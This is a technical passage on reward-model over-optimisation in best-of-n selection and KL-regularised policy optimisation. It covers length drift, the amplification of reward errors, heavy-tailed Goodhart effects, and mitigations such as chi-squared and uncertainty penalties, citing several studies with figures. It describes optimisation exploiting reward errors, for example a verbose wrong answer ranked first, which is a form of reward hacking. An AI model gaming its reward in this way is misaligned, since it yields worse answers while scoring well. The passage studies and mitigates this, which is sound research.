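Best-of-n selection has no exponential, but it has the same weakness. Let U be the rank of a response, meaning the share of reference responses to the prompt that score no higher. If there are no ties, selection multiplies the probability of each response by n·U^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. From this Shapira and colleagues derive

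change in average length = n · Cov_0(L, U^(n−1) | x).

In the unequal-spread example, scores are symmetric around zero at every length, so the average rank is one half at every length and best-of-2 causes no drift. Larger n depends more on the top ranks, where long responses are overrepresented. For the two groups with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.3, numerical integration gives these shares of long responses among those selected:

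| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share long | 50% | 50% | 58% | 73% | 98% |

Both kinds of optimisation reweight responses by their score alone. Average length therefore stays fixed at every optimisation strength if and only if E[L | r, x] is the same at every score. The usual criterion requires instead that E[r | L, x] be the same at every length. The example meets the usual criterion but violates the exact condition. For the whole distribution of length to stay fixed, reward and length must be independent for each prompt.

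Wang and colleagues tested something close to the exact condition. They sampled 50 responses per prompt, ranked them by reward, and calculated the average length at each rank across prompts. If that average were the same at every rank, best-of-n selection from those 50 responses would not change average length, although it could still lengthen responses to some prompts and shorten responses to others. This check is more informative about optimisation than a correlation and takes little more computation.

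Unequal noise variance can also lower true reward. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) assume that the score is the true reward plus normal noise whose variance depends on the true reward. They prove that, as n grows, the true reward of the selected response approaches the value at which the noise variance is largest, even if that value is below average. They call this "scale beats shift", because the chance of an extreme score depends more on the variance than on the mean. In their simulations, the noise was largest for the worst responses in six settings, and in four of these true reward peaked and then fell before n = 512. After the largest fall, the selected responses were worse than random ones. In one of the four settings, the score still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

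Failures of this kind were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models, and found that the few declines in the tail all occurred in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, no reward model given both question and answer produced a clear decline. With a reward model given only the answers, accuracy on competition maths peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256. These tests measured correctness, so they do not show whether length drifted.

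### How selection amplifies small errors

The second-order guarantee of Neyman orthogonality, like the excess-risk theorem of Foster and Syrgkanis, holds only on average over the distribution that produced the data, and selection changes that distribution.

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of each response by nU^(n−1), which is at most n because U^(n−1) is at most 1. The reward's mean squared error can therefore grow by a factor of up to n. For example, a mean squared error of 0.01 on reference responses could reach 1.0 at n = 100.

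The worst case occurs only when the errors fall on the highest-scoring responses. Suppose the reward is exact for 99% of responses but 1 point too high for the top-scoring 1%, so the mean squared error is 0.01. Best-of-100 selects from that 1% with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the mean squared error among selected responses is 0.63. If the errors were unrelated to the scores, selection would not amplify them. But overrating a response raises its score, so some concentration of errors among the top scores is normal.

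Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound on the shortfall in true reward relative to a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

C/n + √(n·ε²),

where ε² is the mean squared error on reference responses, and C measures how rarely the reference policy writes the comparison policy's responses. The first term falls as more draws make a good response likelier. The second rises as selection finds more of the errors, and Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the shortfall really does grow at that rate. Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall can scale with ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves ε. For ε = 0.1, that is 0.22 against 0.1, before constants.

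Suppose a nuisance error of size δ causes an error of about δ² in a Neyman-orthogonal reward on reference responses. Best-of-n sampling can raise this reward error to √n·δ². With δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the error rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The error of a non-orthogonal reward could rise from δ to 1.0, so orthogonality keeps its relative advantage. If δ shrinks like M^(−1/4), where M is the number of comparisons, the amplified error of the orthogonal reward is at most about √(n/M), or 0.03 for n = 100 and M = 100,000.

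The nuisance remainder is therefore probably not the main danger in best-of-n selection. The same factor of n applies to errors that orthogonality does not reduce, such as errors from limited comparisons and undeclared biases.

The KL-regularised policy's weights are not capped at n, because they grow exponentially with the reward. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out that a small prediction error under the reference distribution does not by itself control the value of the resulting policy. They analyse a simplified two-layer network and fit it with exponential weights, so that it is most accurate on the high-reward responses that the policy favours. The weights make learning harder as β falls, which limits how strongly one can safely optimise. In practice, the weights would have to come from an imperfect preliminary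 reward, which narrows the safe range.

This also fits the scaling rule of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in which the useful divergence grows with log M. If squared error falls like 1/M, selection can multiply it by up to about M before it becomes large. Best-of-M sampling can multiply it by up to that factor, and its divergence from the reference policy is roughly log M nats.

### Limiting the optimisation

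Developers can limit the drift by optimising less. In the unequal-spread example, stopping at t = 0.5 keeps it to 0.08 standard deviations. But weaker optimisation also achieves less real improvement, and it is hard to know where to stop.

Divergence from the reference policy is an unreliable guide to a policy's exposure to reward errors. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains that one policy may move far in directions where the score is accurate, while another may need only a small move to reach an exploit. The two-group example illustrates the second case. Best-of-n stays within log n − (n − 1)/n nats of the reference policy, which is 3.6 nats at n = 100, yet 98% of the selected responses are long.

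*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty fails altogether if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose one in 10¹² of the reference policy's responses has a score that is 10,000 points too high. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time gains 100 points of average score, though true reward need not improve at all. Its divergence from the reference is only about 0.01·log(10¹⁰) − 0.01, or 0.22 nats. An upper limit on scores rules out the extreme case, but a policy with a small divergence can still have a large error in its average score.

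Gui and colleagues reach a matching result for best-of-n, assuming that true reward is bounded and the noise is independent of it. As in Gao and colleagues' analysis, true reward keeps rising as n grows if the noise is normal. With Laplace noise, which has somewhat heavier tails, it levels off. With still heavier-tailed noise, such as Student's t, it eventually falls back to the average for a random response.

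They also propose a way to choose n from data. At n = 64, almost half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, so average accuracy across all scores is a poor guide to them. The method splits responses with known correctness into two halves. It uses the first half to set a cap on n if the top four responses by score are worse than average, and the second half to measure the benefit. This test reliably predicted where a cap would help, about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. However, the method needs correctness labels, and it cannot test values of n larger than the pool of responses.

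### Penalising uncertainty

The other reply is pessimism, which lowers the score of a response when the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. Huang and colleagues do this through the optimisation rule. They replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, whose optimal policy weights each response by

max{0, (r(x,y) − λ(x))/β}, where λ(x) is a constant for the prompt.

These weights grow in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially, so no response becomes more than about R_max/β times as likely, where R_max is the highest possible reward. Drawing more samples makes the method follow this policy more closely but does not make it greedier. Its guarantee therefore does not worsen as n grows, and with a well-chosen β it achieves the best possible dependence on ε.

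Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that approach too conservative and penalise individual responses instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. If the network predicts those features badly for a new response, that response is probably unlike its training data, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate up to 512 answers per question and an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score them. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but also applied it to harder maths (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

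| Selection by | GSM8K: peak → n = 512 | MATH-500: peak → n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: peak → n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty cut the loss from over-optimisation from about 8 points to 1.5 and raised peak accuracy. The penalty's weight mattered only moderately. Accuracy at n = 512 was 76% with a weight of 0.4 and 80–81% with weights of 0.6 to 0.8. Using a random network's features instead of the reward model's worked much less well, with accuracy of at most 75%, so the benefit depends on what the reward model has learned to represent.

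In the second row, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on both harder tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combination still fell 7.5 points from its peak. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding unusual answers, and the reward model contributed little or did harm. A stronger reward model might contribute more. The experiment used a small policy and an old reward model, on questions with definite answers.

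The pessimistic penalty can affect length without measuring it. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was verbose, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A length correction removes a known average effect where there are data to estimate it, whereas the penalty discourages responses for which there are few data, whatever makes them unusual. Yu and colleagues did not combine the two methods or report how response length changed with n.

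In the unequal-spread example, the mean correction lacks a penalty on spread. Subtracting t(1 + aL)²/2 from the reward adds this penalty, which cancels the bonus at strength t and leaves the distribution of length unchanged. But the designer has to know how spread varies with length and adjust the penalty whenever t changes. If the spread reflects real differences in quality, the penalty also loses some of the best long answers. A penalty on unusual-looking responses carries a similar risk, because a good answer much longer than the training examples may look like an exploit.
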